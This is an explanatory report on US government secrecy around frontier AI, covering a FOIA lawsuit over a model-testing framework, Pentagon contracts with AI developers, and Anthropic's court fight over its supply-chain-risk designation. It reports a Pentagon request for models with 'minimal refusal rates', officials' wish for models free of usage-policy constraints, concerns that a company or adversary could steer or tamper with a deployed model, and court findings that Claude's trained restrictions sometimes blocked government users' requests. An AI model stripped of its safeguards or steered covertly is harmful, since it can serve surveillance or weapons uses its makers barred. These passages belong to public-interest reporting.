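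Disclosure could help attackers as well as developers. A detailed benchmark might reveal which targets the NSA considers vulnerable, or describe a technique that works. Parts of the procedure are also sensitive, because a thief could use a description of where officials store an unreleased model, or break into any trusted partners it names. The Congressional Research Service raised a related concern that federal systems could become targets if they hold sensitive details about models. These are reasons to redact certain passages, but hardly to withhold the definition of a covered model or who decides an appeal.

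Secrecy also hurts defenders. In an article attached to Hendrix's declaration, Merve Hickok pointed out that even many cybersecurity staff at companies running critical infrastructure would not learn how the models had scored. In his case for public benchmarks, also attached, Jake Taylor argues that the value of trusted, independent testing standards outweighs the risk of showing them to adversaries. His argument seems too broad for a test built around secret vulnerabilities, but it could well apply to general methods.

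Finally, companies may refuse to cooperate unless they trust officials to keep their secrets. The order provides for confidentiality and the protection of intellectual property, and a developer would want both before handing over an unreleased model. This concern justifies protecting the model, its test results and probably the developer's customer list, but it is a much weaker reason to withhold the framework's text. The government wrote the framework for general use and went through it with competing companies, so it is unlikely to contain any one company's secrets.

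Protect Democracy made a similar distinction in its complaint. It wanted the framework's text, the terms, the participants' names and the criteria for access. It said it was not seeking classified information, including the benchmarks and the threshold.

### Protect Democracy sues

Protect Democracy sent its 7 August requests to ONCD, the White House science office, the Treasury, and the Commerce Department bureau that had issued the June directive. It sought records on the terms, participants and legal authority of both the framework and GOLD EAGLE.

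Protect Democracy's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026) describes how the agencies responded to its request for expedited handling. ONCD replied on the tenth day, the deadline for that decision, that it would need more than 20 days, citing limited resources to find and review the records. Protect Democracy treated this as a refusal and appealed. The White House science office told Protect Democracy to deliver its request another way, which it did on 25 August. The Commerce bureau and the Treasury did not acknowledge the requests in time.

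Protect Democracy sued on 1 September in the federal district court in Washington and asked for a preliminary injunction, a court order made before the full case is heard. It wanted the order to require the agencies to finish searching by 15 September and to release the records or justify withholding them by 30 September. To get the injunction, it had to persuade a judge that it would probably win the case, that delay would cause irreparable harm, that the order would not unduly harm others and that the public interest favoured the order.

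The irreparable harm argument was about timing, since Congress was about to decide on the law behind GOLD EAGLE, new models were going through review every few weeks or months, and California legislators were about to vote on AI standards without having seen the federal ones. Judges in the same court had sometimes ordered faster processing for similar reasons, including for records about the 2020 census and the warrantless wiretapping programme of the 2000s. EPIC had failed to show such harm in 2019, when it asked for immediate processing of the national AI commission's records, but that case involved no equally clear deadline for a decision by Congress.

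The two sides reached an agreement before a judge decided the question. In a joint status report on 15 September, Protect Democracy narrowed its request to the framework's text, the GOLD EAGLE terms given to AI companies, documents identifying the trusted partners, and records of the legal authority for both programmes, according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026). The request no longer covered records of which developers had joined the framework.

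On 30 October ONCD replied for all four agencies. They had found 30 records, totalling 60 pages, and withheld them all in full. The letter said officials could not reasonably separate out any part for release. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported this as a refusal to produce key documents despite the September agreement. It is unclear whether the agreement committed the government to releasing anything, or only to processing the requests and explaining any refusal.

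### What the government withheld, and why

With the letter came a Vaughn index. Bot Mutiny's account of it shows three groups of records:

| Records | Pages | Exemptions claimed |
|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated 31 July 2026 | 7 | 1 (classified information), 3 (another statute) and 5 (internal deliberations and legal advice) |
| A draft executive order on AI security, dated 24 May 2026 | 7 | 5 |
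| 28 emails and letters to AI developers about trusted partners, dated 25 June to 17 September 2026 | 46 | 1, 3 and 4 (confidential business information) |

The claim that the framework is classified is surprising, because the official who spoke to Axios three days after the date on the document had implied that it was unclassified. The official may have spoken imprecisely, only part of the document may be classified, or officials may have classified it later. In the letter, the government said that disclosure could cause "grave damage to national security". Outsiders do not know whether the government showed the text to company employees without security clearances on 4 August, but if it did, a judge may find this claim hard to accept.

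For Exemption 3, the government relies on the same 2015 law that supports GOLD EAGLE. That law protects technical information about threats and defences that companies share with the government. It does not obviously cover a whole set of government procedures for reviewing AI models, although a passage within them might qualify.

Under Exemption 5, the government claims privileges for presidential communications, internal deliberations and legal advice. The deliberations claim looks weak for the framework, because officials had announced it was complete and shared it with companies that had their own interests in it. The presidential communications claim may be stronger, because that privilege can cover finished documents as well as drafts.

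The government has a better case for withholding the draft executive order. The draft includes discussion between ONCD and the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel about legal authority, and Exemption 5 normally protects such advice. But the draft was the only record the government listed on the legal basis for either programme, and it dates from nine days before the president signed the order. Either the agencies wrote nothing else that met the request, or their search missed other records. Protect Democracy could challenge the search as well as the exemptions.

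The earliest of the emails dates from 25 June, the day before trusted partners regained access to Mythos 5, so officials were clearing partners more than a month before the framework was finished. The government also said that it drew the partners from confidential customer lists that ONCD had received. This suggests that developers propose their own customers and officials approve them. As Protect Democracy feared, independent researchers and small open-source projects that are not already customers may be unable to become partners unless developers add them to their lists.

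Companies usually keep customer lists private, so the government has a plausible claim under Exemption 4 for many of the names. The claim would be weaker for partners that have announced their own access. Officials could release the number of partners and their industries, which would help answer the concern about favouritism without identifying anyone.

None of the 30 records is described as containing the terms for joining GOLD EAGLE. Companies may be taking part without written terms, or the agencies may not have found them.

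A recent decision by the same court could help Protect Democracy. In *Project for Priv. & Surveillance Accountability, Inc. v. ODNI* (2025), according to the Justice Department's summary, the judge rejected the Office of the Director of National Intelligence's claims under Exemptions 1 and 3 because the office had used "identical boilerplate language" and had not explained the specific harm from releasing each document. The office also had not made clear what was on which page. If the judge in Protect Democracy's case finds the same faults in ONCD's index, the government may be able to fix them by submitting a fuller explanation, so winning that argument would not guarantee release.

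Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on the exemptions by 6 November. The judge could read the seven-page framework in private before deciding. Even if Protect Democracy wins the full text, the benchmark and the threshold will stay secret, because it never asked for them.

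## Pentagon agreements with frontier AI companies and what has been disclosed

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, the three companies that sent edits to the White House's draft framework, had already signed Pentagon agreements worth up to $200 million each in the summer of 2025, as had xAI. In May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies to run AI on its classified networks. It did not publish the text of any of these agreements, so outsiders have had to piece the terms together from a FOIA lawsuit, leaks to reporters and extracts that OpenAI posted.

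### The four awards of 2025

OpenAI's award came first, on 16 June 2025. Breaking Defense's *‘OpenAI For Government’ launches with $200M win from Pentagon CDAO* (2025) noted that the Pentagon and the company gave few details of what OpenAI would build. On 14 July the CDAO (2025) announced all four awards together. It said the companies would develop AI agents for combat, intelligence and office work, but gave no examples of the agents' tasks.

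OpenAI's Pentagon award was an other transaction agreement, according to the federal award record reproduced in HigherGov's *Other Transaction Agreement HQ08832590012*, and so was Anthropic's. The CDAO, however, called the agreements "contract awards", and DefenseScoop's *Experts worry about transparency, unforeseen risks as DOD forges ahead* described them as contracts under which the Pentagon would order services as needed.

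The agreements' legal form affected what outsiders could learn or challenge. The record lists OpenAI's agreement as openly competed but does not give the number of bidders or link to a notice inviting proposals. A losing company could not have protested the choice of winner to GAO. Each agreement was too small to require advance notice to Congress, though together they could total $800 million.

Even the price of OpenAI's agreement is unclear. The Pentagon announced it as worth $200 million and initially committed just under $2 million. At the end of March 2026, the award record still showed only $2 million committed and listed the agreement's potential value as $1,999,999, about a hundredth of the announced figure. The Pentagon may not have ordered much by then. When DefenseScoop asked in 2025 whether the Pentagon had ordered anything under the four deals, an official declined to answer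 directly.

### Eight companies on classified networks

On 1 May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements with SpaceX (which by then owned xAI), OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. According to the Department of War's *Classified Networks AI Agreements*, the companies would deploy their AI "for lawful operational use" on networks at Impact Level 6, which is for secret data, and Impact Level 7, which is for the most sensitive material. Anthropic, whose models were already running on classified networks, was not included because of its dispute with the Pentagon over contract terms.

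A Pentagon spokesperson said some companies were under contract and others were still finalising details of their agreements, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026). The Pentagon did not disclose when the models would be available or how much, if anything, it would pay. Federal News Network's *DoD strikes deals with major tech firms to deploy AI* (2026) reported that it was unclear how the military planned to use the new tools.

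Tom's Hardware's *Google signs classified Pentagon AI deal* reports that Google obtained its classified access through an amendment to its existing contract. OpenAI's 2025 agreement was also expanded by amendment. The Pentagon could therefore use an agreement it had presented as prototype work to put a model on secret networks, apparently without a new public call for proposals. The Pentagon did not identify the legal form of its agreements with the newer suppliers.

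| Subject | 2025 awards | May 2026 agreements |
|---|---|---|
| Contract text | Not published | Not published |
| Legal form | Other transaction agreement, in the notice of OpenAI's award; "contract awards" in the joint announcement | "Agreements" |
| Purpose | Prototype AI agents for combat, intelligence and office work | Combining data, understanding a situation and supporting decisions; no specific missions |
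| Price | Up to $200 million each | Not announced |
| Testing done | Not announced; an official later said the Pentagon would assess risks during prototyping | Not announced |
| Limits on use | None in the CDAO's announcement; OpenAI said its own policies applied, including a ban on weapons work | "Lawful operational use" |
| Reasons for choosing these companies | General praise for leading US developers | General praise for leading developers |

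Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat on the Senate Armed Services Committee, wrote to Hegseth on 6 July that the Pentagon had given no details of the contracts beyond the lawful-use standard, despite earlier requests. Warren (2026) asked for the full text, including changes proposed during negotiations, and whether all eight companies had accepted the same terms. She also asked how the Pentagon compared the accuracy of different models, and why it had chosen Reflection, which had not yet released a model publicly. She asked whether officials had discussed that award with Donald Trump Jr. or his representatives.

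The next day Senator Elizabeth Warren urged seven of the companies to publish their contracts themselves, according to her office's *Warren Presses DoD for Answers on Military AI Contracts* (2026). The seven did not include OpenAI, to which she had written in March. She asked for answers by 20 July. In September reporters were still seeking most of the classified-network agreements through a lawsuit.

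### What The Intercept obtained

The Intercept, a news site, sued the Pentagon under FOIA with help from Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology. It obtained more than 400 pages, many heavily redacted, covering the four 2025 agreements and later amendments. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) describes relationships that go well beyond selling software.

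All four agreements have an "information sharing" provision. The Pentagon may give the companies data for testing models on military tasks, brief them on missions and threats, and share its plans for adopting AI. In return, the companies give feedback on those plans and brief officials on how their models perform and where the technology is heading. They also take part in tabletop exercises, in which participants talk through an imagined crisis. Google was to run seminars on "responsible AI" and brief the Pentagon on how adversaries use AI.

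The agreements also provide for "risk forecasting, and threat ideation exercises", in which the companies predict what dangers their next models might bring. The stated reason is that the companies are good at this and can help the Pentagon "avoid strategic surprise".

Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer who is now chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, called this a conflict of interest. She said the companies had so far offered little evidence for their forecasts and had favoured risks that suited them, such as an AI arms race. She argued that independent assessment would serve the public better.

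Her objection is strongest where the companies advise on adoption, because a company that hopes to sell more AI to the military has an interest in how much the military decides to use. The case against asking developers about risks is weaker, because they see a new model's abilities first and the Pentagon would be careless not to ask. It would be a problem if officials relied on the developers' forecasts instead of independent tests, but the documents, as reported, do not show whether they did.

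The companies can give this advice in private, because the advisory committee law does not cover advice each gives separately under a contract. OpenAI has also described a planned working group of AI developers, cloud providers and Pentagon officials to discuss privacy and national security. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* does not mention members from outside government and industry. The law might apply to the group if it gives the Pentagon collective advice.

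As the work expanded, the government added products and services to the agreements but redacted their descriptions, citing military secrecy and corporate confidentiality. In an OpenAI amendment dated 27 February 2026, it disclosed a clause on placing company engineers with military users, including in "warfighting support settings", but blacked out an entire section headed "System Oversight".

The Intercept found no such section in the documents it had received on Google and xAI. The two companies' agreements for classified networks, which the government had not yet released, may still contain oversight terms.

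Sophia Goodfriend, a researcher at Cambridge who studies AI and warfare, thought the close relationship cast doubt on the limits companies said they had placed on military use. That relationship does give companies a reason not to complain, but a company with engineers on site may be better able to notice misuse than one that only sells access. The redacted section could show whether OpenAI's engineers have such a role.

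### A clause that may or may not be in the contract

One released document, an amendment labelled P00003, contains a request for a version of OpenAI's technology with "minimal refusal rates". *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) reports that the document's status is disputed. OpenAI said that the Pentagon had proposed the wording, that the company rejected it and that the signed agreement does not include it. The Pentagon also said the document was a draft.

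There is evidence against that account. The Intercept had asked only for final, signed documents, and none of the documents it received was marked as a draft. A separate paper that both sides signed on 6 February indicates that OpenAI agreed that day to the contents of an expanded P00003. A Justice Department lawyer first confirmed that the document was the signed version. Hours later, after The Intercept had contacted OpenAI, the lawyer asked The Intercept's reporters to disregard the confirmation.

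None of this proves that OpenAI accepted the clause, since government offices sometimes release the wrong version of a document. (The Intercept disclosed that it is suing OpenAI over copyright.) But in both accounts the Pentagon wanted the wording, and only the final text can show whether it was included.

The clause could be meant to reduce unnecessary refusals. An ordinary chatbot might refuse to summarise a report on roadside bombs for an army engineer because the subject is explosives. But developers also use refusals to enforce their limits on surveillance or weapons. Outsiders could not tell which kind of refusal the Pentagon wanted to reduce without reading the surrounding text, much of which the government had redacted.

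### Leaks, company statements and a court filing

OpenAI has published part of its agreement for classified networks. One passage prohibits "deliberate tracking, surveillance, or monitoring" of Americans, including through personal data bought from companies. OpenAI told The Intercept that the signed agreement also rules out using its technology to direct autonomous weapons or make high-stakes automated decisions. In June 2025 an OpenAI official had told Breaking Defense that the company's policies prohibited using its technology to develop or use any weapons. The later promise is much narrower, and the public has not seen the negotiations in between.

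Google's terms became public through a leak to The Information. eWeek's *Google’s New Pentagon AI Deal Sparks Concern Over ‘Irreparable Damage’* reports that both sides agree the system "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. But Google has no right to veto lawful government decisions, and it must help adjust its safety settings when the government asks. OpenAI says it keeps "full discretion" over its safety mechanisms, according to Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026). Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, criticised his employer's deal for relying on "aspirational language with no legal restrictions".

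The companies' terms differ, although Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI, xAI, Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon had accepted lawful-purpose language similar to Google's. One unnamed supplier said its agreement required human oversight in certain situations, according to Emirates 24/7's *Pentagon inks AI deals with Google, Microsoft, AWS, Nvidia, OpenAI, SpaceX*. Outsiders cannot tell whether the other companies' agreements include a similar requirement.

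The most specific information about military use came from the Pentagon, in a lawsuit over a Mississippi power plant that supplies data centres running xAI's chatbot, Grok. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, filed a statement supporting the Justice Department's effort to have the suit dismissed. Stanley disclosed that US forces had used Grok to help deploy "over 2,000 munitions to 2,000 distinct targets" in the first four days of fighting in Iran, according to C4ISRNET's *The unlikely role of Operation Epic Fury* (2026).

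The figure shows how widely the military was using Grok, but not what the model did. Using Grok to suggest targets would raise very different questions from using it to schedule aircraft. It would also matter whether anyone had tested Grok for the task. Warren had already objected in March to Grok's access to classified systems, citing reports that several agencies, including the NSA, had raised concerns about the model (Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, *Warren Raises Questions About Pentagon Granting Classified Access to Elon Musk’s Grok*, 2026).

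### Officials' own use, and the missing inventory

The War Horse, a nonprofit newsroom that covers the military, has tried to find out how the Pentagon's leaders use generative AI themselves. On 31 July 2026 it requested records created by the secretary of defense, the deputy secretary, under secretaries, assistant secretaries, the head of the CDAO and key advisers. It had not received them when it sued on 15 September. The main concern, according to *DDF Sues Department of Defense Over Failure to Disclose Senior Leadership’s Records* (2026) by Democracy Defenders Fund, which represents The War Horse, is whether officials are typing classified or other sensitive material into commercial systems.

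The group did not present evidence that they are. The records could help settle the question, but the Pentagon could probably withhold many prompts as classified or as part of internal deliberations. It would find it harder to justify withholding which products each office uses or whether officials have had any training. Even a strong request may take a long time. The Department of War says in its FOIA report that staff shortages are hindering its programme, and it promises a plan to reduce the backlog.

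The public can learn the basics of how most civilian agencies use AI without suing. The White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) publishes an inventory of federal AI uses. The 2025 edition has 3,611 entries from 56 agencies, about twice as many as the year before, according to Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026). Agencies classed 445 of these as "high-impact". The entries include the Department of Veterans Affairs' tool for summarising clinical data and 25 listings of Anthropic's Claude, mostly from the State Department and the health department.

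The Pentagon and the intelligence agencies do not have to report their uses of AI. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2026) excludes AI that is part of a national security system or that intelligence agencies use. GAO left the Pentagon out of its review of agencies' AI inventories because the Pentagon is exempt from some of the reporting requirements.

Secrecy only partly explains the gap. GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's main AI platform, also handles unclassified office work. *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026) reported in August that staff could now use a military version of ChatGPT there for jobs such as filling out travel forms. A civilian agency would normally have to list a tool like that. The Pentagon could also list its unclassified office tools, leaving out any whose purpose would reveal something about an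 operation.

### Who had tested the models

Soon after the 2025 awards, DefenseScoop asked the CDAO how it had checked that the four companies' models were safe for military use. An official replied that the Pentagon would assess "opportunities and risks" during prototyping and was following "risk management practices". The official declined to elaborate.

Khlaaf told DefenseScoop that independent assessment of suppliers' claims had always been a core requirement for military systems, and that proper testing takes longer than the CDAO took to arrange the awards. She thought the models would probably fail the usual defence standards. Just before the awards, Grok had praised Hitler after xAI changed its instructions. She cited this as evidence that a company or an adversary could steer a model that soldiers relied on. She also warned that models could leak sensitive military data used to train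 them, and that small errors in routine office work could build up and eventually affect decisions about the use of force.

The Pentagon can reasonably argue that in 2025 it made sense to do much of the testing after signing, because a prototype agreement is partly a way to find out whether something works. Khlaaf has warned, however, that experiments with real military data also carry risks. The Pentagon's argument is less persuasive for 2026, when the models were moving onto classified networks and into combat operations. The Pentagon may have tested them thoroughly by then, but its May announcement did not mention any tests or results.

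Jack Shanahan, a retired general who led the Pentagon's first central AI office, called the CDAO's reply a "missed opportunity". He said he had talked openly about testing in that job, without discussing anything sensitive, because "I owe it to people". He wanted the government to combine the companies' results with its own tests, and to disclose whether it had received the models' weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves. With the weights, government testers could examine a model in much more depth. Anthropic told DefenseScoop that it did not share its weights but did rigorous safety testing.

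Other critics were more concerned about the pace of adoption. Warren called it "alarming" and noted that the Pentagon's main evidence of success was how much its staff used AI. More than 1.3 million people had used GenAI.mil in the five months to May. Such figures can reflect pressure to use AI as well as its usefulness. In *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026), one official described telling staff not to bring work in until they had run it through AI at least once.

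Vivian Dong, of the legal group that helped The Intercept, said the public deserved to know how the Pentagon was using AI and under what constraints. The Brennan Center for Justice, a legal research and advocacy group, has argued for rules and oversight at every stage from purchase to deployment. Congress could have debated the models' use before they reached classified networks, but contracts settled questions that legislators had left open. Axios reported in April that Congress's work on military AI had stalled.

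### The Pentagon's reasons for moving fast and saying little

Officials' main argument is speed. One told Vincent in August that the Pentagon was "moving at wartime speed" to deploy capabilities faster than its adversaries could adapt. Some staff think the Pentagon is still too slow. Another official said they could do in 20 minutes with a personal Claude subscription what would take four hours on government systems.

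The need for speed is a good argument against a long public consultation before each purchase, but it is much less relevant to publishing the terms afterwards. Although redacting a contract takes staff time, it need not delay anyone using the model.

The Pentagon also wants to avoid depending on one supplier. Emil Michael, its under secretary for research and engineering, told CNBC that doing so would be "irresponsible", according to DefenseScoop's *DOD expands its classified AI work with 8 companies*. In September he said that the leading model can change every month. Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon adviser now at Georgetown University, agreed that variety was valuable, partly because staff who compare several models learn that each has different weaknesses. She called the May agreements "long overdue" and said the Pentagon now had to train users not to trust AI too readily.

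With several suppliers, the Pentagon should find it easier to insist on openness, because it could more readily replace a company that refused. It should also be able to compare models fairly. So far the public has heard mostly impressions of how the models perform. Michael said that military users liked newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" than Anthropic's models and found Grok faster than both, but he cited no test results.

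Officials can also cite an internal review by Task Force Lima, which the CDAO ran from 2023. The task force studied the reliability and value of generative AI for almost 18 months, and in December 2024 it effectively approved the technology, with extensive technical safeguards and precautions. This is evidence that the Pentagon deliberated before adopting chatbots. But the task force finished before the companies had built the models they supplied in 2026, and its general approval is not evidence of how well those models work.

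### What could be published

Secrecy about missions and technical configurations is easy to justify. An adversary that knew which version of a model a unit used to sort drone footage could study that version and learn how to fool it. Secrecy is just as easy to justify for the exact settings of safety filters, the location of the companies' engineers and any weakness that testers have found but that hasn't been fixed. Khlaaf's warnings about tampering strengthen this case, because knowing where the military uses a model helps anyone trying to tamper with it.

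Some of the limits on use are already public. The Pentagon has announced the lawful-use standard, and its directive on autonomous weapons, which requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", is public. OpenAI has posted its clause on surveillance. The directive already carries the risk that officials might worry about, which is that an adversary would learn what American forces have promised not to do. It is hard to see how publishing the equivalent clause in Microsoft's or Oracle's agreement would endanger an operation.

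Commercial secrecy may justify withholding a company's unit prices or technical proposal. It is a weaker reason to withhold the rules on what the government may do with the product, particularly when the company has described them in public. The companies might not want rivals to see which concessions they won, but the Pentagon could avoid this problem by offering every company a standard clause, as GSA did for civilian agencies.

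The Pentagon could also publish most of its test standards. It could disclose whether someone other than the supplier tests each model, what kinds of failure the testers look for, and who can stop a deployment after a bad result, while withholding the test questions and scores. Readers would then know whether Khlaaf's criticism still applied, without learning how to defeat a model.

Some passages will be hard to divide into what can be released and what has to be withheld. The redacted "System Oversight" section might describe monitoring software in ways that could help an intruder, or it might say who reviews complaints of misuse. A judge could check whether the government has released everything that can be separated from the secret material. In the Mississippi case, officials revealed how many targets Grok had helped to strike when that suited their legal argument, which makes it harder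 to accept that every line about oversight must stay secret.

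## The Anthropic dispute and the courts as a check on contract terms

The public knows more about Anthropic's negotiations with the Pentagon than about any other AI company's, because Anthropic's broke down. Anthropic refused to let the military use its Claude models for every lawful purpose. The Pentagon labelled the company a supply-chain risk, and Anthropic sued in two courts. In August 2026 a judge in California found that the government had unconstitutionally retaliated against Anthropic. A month later an appeals court in Washington upheld the Pentagon's exclusion of Claude under a different law.

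### How a private negotiation became public

US defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. Judge Rita Lin gives the fullest account of what followed in the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic had loosened its usual rules so that Pentagon users could use Claude for offensive cyber operations and for analysing foreign intelligence. It still barred them from using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for "lethal autonomous warfare", in which a system picks and attacks a target without a person deciding.

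The Pentagon worked within these limits for a long time. During that period it gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance, after 18 months of vetting, and signed the $200 million agreement of July 2025. In talks that autumn about putting Claude on GenAI.mil, officials told Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" instead of the existing limits. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two.

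Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, exchanged emails and draft contract language from December to early March. Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and that AI made surveillance possible "in ways that existing law was not written to address". He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon switch to another supplier. Michael later said that, at a December meeting, Anthropic's leaders had expected the Pentagon to call them in real time if it needed an exception to a limit. That expectation understandably alarmed military officials.

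The argument became public in January. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued the AI strategy that requires "any lawful use" terms, Amodei published a long essay calling for "bright red lines", and people familiar with the talks spoke to reporters. On 24 February Hegseth met Amodei and gave him until 5 pm on 27 February to accept. If Anthropic refused, Hegseth would designate it a supply-chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the limits. Lin later pointed out that the first threat treated Anthropic as a danger and the second treated it as essential to national security.

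Amodei refused in a public statement on 26 February. The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation on X and told the military's contractors to end "any commercial activity with Anthropic". He signed the formal determination on 3 March. On 4 March Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

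### What "any lawful use" permits

Under an "any lawful use" term, the supplier gives up the right to forbid uses that the law allows. The law still forbids many uses. The Fourth Amendment restricts searches, for example, and the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act restricts spying inside the United States. But as Tillipman points out, when the government uses a model, it interprets those laws first, and often no one else does.

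Suppose an agency holds location records for several million phones, and its lawyers conclude that it may search them without a warrant. Its staff could look up a few hundred people by hand, but a model could profile every phone's owner. Anthropic's limit would forbid such profiling even if the lawyers were right, while an "any lawful use" term would leave the decision to them.

The effect on weapons is similar, because the Pentagon wrote its own directive on autonomous weapons and can rewrite it. Unless a contract specifies the directive as it stood on a certain date, the permitted uses could expand without anyone changing the contract.

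In his strategy, Hegseth also tells officials to use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". Tillipman reads this as covering the safeguards built into a model as well as contract terms. The Pentagon's request to OpenAI for a version of its technology with "minimal refusal rates" fits that reading.

### OpenAI's deal and its amendment

Hours after Hegseth's post, OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon, which it had negotiated in a few days. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, later admitted that the deal was "rushed" and "looked opportunistic and sloppy". The agreement allowed any lawful use and referred to existing laws and policies on surveillance and autonomous weapons. OpenAI said these would apply "as they exist today", which should protect against later changes, but outsiders would need the full text to judge how well.

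Hundreds of OpenAI and Google employees signed an open letter backing Anthropic's position, and a user boycott of OpenAI helped push Claude to the top of Apple's App Store. By 2 March Altman had posted amendments. The main one bars anyone, "consistent with applicable laws", from "intentionally" using the system for domestic surveillance of Americans. OpenAI also said the Pentagon had affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, would not use OpenAI's services without a new agreement.

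The new wording clearly forbids officials to use the model to monitor Americans on purpose, but it is much less clear whether it covers an analyst who asks the model to map a foreign suspect's contacts and receives profiles of a dozen Americans. Tillipman warns that the word "intentionally" could "swallow the prohibition" in such cases, because compliance would depend on how officials described the task. The word "deliberate" raises the same problem in another passage that OpenAI has published. The phrase "consistent with applicable laws" may also let the government decide how far the prohibition extends.

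OpenAI also relies on technical controls. It says it runs the model only in the cloud, operates its own filters and has security-cleared staff involved. These controls may be the most useful protection, since they could stop a forbidden use as it happens, while a contract dispute would take months or years. But the published terms don't settle what happens if a filter blocks something lawful, and Altman told employees, "You do not get to make operational decisions."

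The employees and customers got results within days, although it is hard to separate their influence. But they did not change the industry's direction. Google signed its own lawful-use agreement for classified work less than two months later.

### Two laws and two rulings

Hegseth relied on two laws that let officials exclude a technology supplier from sensitive systems. Congress passed the first in 2010 to protect military systems, and the second, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, in 2018. Croxton (2026) reports in *Anthropic loses legal fight to shed DOD's designation as a 'supply-chain risk'* that the government more typically applies the "supply-chain risk" label to companies it suspects of ties to hostile governments. Challenges under the 2018 law must go straight to the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, so on 9 March Anthropic filed one case there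 and another in California.

In California, Lin blocked the government's measures on 26 March. The important facts were undisputed, so Lin ruled without a trial on 27 August, finding for Anthropic on most of its claims.

Lin found that the government had punished Anthropic for its public criticism, in violation of the First Amendment. Much of her evidence came from the government's own documents. The Pentagon's entire justification was a four-page memo in which Michael wrote that the risk had grown partly because Anthropic was behaving in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". The government argued that it would have seen the same risk if Anthropic had refused quietly. Lin was not persuaded, because the limits had been in place for two years and nobody had recorded a supply-chain concern until the dispute became public.

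The Northern District of California also held that Anthropic should have had notice and a chance to respond before the government acted. In the memo, Michael warned that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during an operation. Anthropic submitted evidence that it can't access a model once the Pentagon has deployed it. The government did not dispute this, but then argued that Anthropic might tamper with a future version. Lin replied that the Pentagon tests each version and decides when to install it.

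Finally, Lin held that the Pentagon had violated the 2010 law, which covers covert sabotage by an "adversary" rather than a supplier's open position in a negotiation. Officials had not explained to Congress why milder measures would fail. The risk assessment should have come from the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael wrote it while negotiating the contract. Lin rejected Anthropic's separate claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers and left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier.

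The appeals court was more sympathetic to the government from the start, and in April it refused to suspend the exclusion. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the court weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judges managing military purchases during a war. At the hearing in May, the government's lawyer said there was a "very real prospect of new red lines", according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026).

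On 25 September the D.C. Circuit ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, wrote that the Pentagon had "ample support" for its conclusion. Anthropic admits that it trains restrictions into Claude, and these had more than once stopped the model from doing what government users asked. A recent dispute over whether the contract barred Claude's use in an overseas operation had also left the Pentagon unsure that the model would work when needed.

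| Question | California, 27 August | D.C. Circuit majority, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Which law? | The 2010 law | The 2018 law |
| Who can be a risk? | An "adversary" who may sabotage or "subvert" a system | "Any person" who may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" one |
| Was Anthropic a risk? | No: it had stated its terms openly, and nothing suggested sabotage | Yes: its restrictions might stop Claude from working as the Pentagon needed |
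| Why did the Pentagon act? | To punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused a term the Pentagon considered essential |
| Was the procedure fair? | No: Anthropic needed notice beforehand | Yes: the Pentagon gave prompt notice and a fair chance to contest the decision |

The third judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, dissented over whether Anthropic fell within the 2018 law's definition of a supply-chain risk. At the May hearing she had called Hegseth's decision "a spectacular overreach" and had seen no evidence of malice, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Katsas and Rao had been more concerned that AI models are unpredictable, and Rao called Claude "a fundamental black box". The same is true of every large language model, including those the Pentagon bought instead, and Lin had treated this as a reason not to single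 out Anthropic.

The disagreement arose partly because the two laws are worded differently and partly because the cases differed in scope. Lin was also judging the government-wide ban and the order to contractors, and the government conceded that no statute authorised that order. The appeals court was reviewing only the exclusion from the Pentagon's own supply chain. The Pentagon could have had a genuine reason to stop using Claude and still have gone further to punish Anthropic.

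The majority's best point is that a commander needs to know whether a tool will work. But this mainly supports buying a different tool, which Anthropic had offered to help the government do. The government answered that its ordinary purchasing powers would not address the use of Claude inside other contractors' products. That is a better reason for a formal exclusion, although Michael had not mentioned it in his memo.

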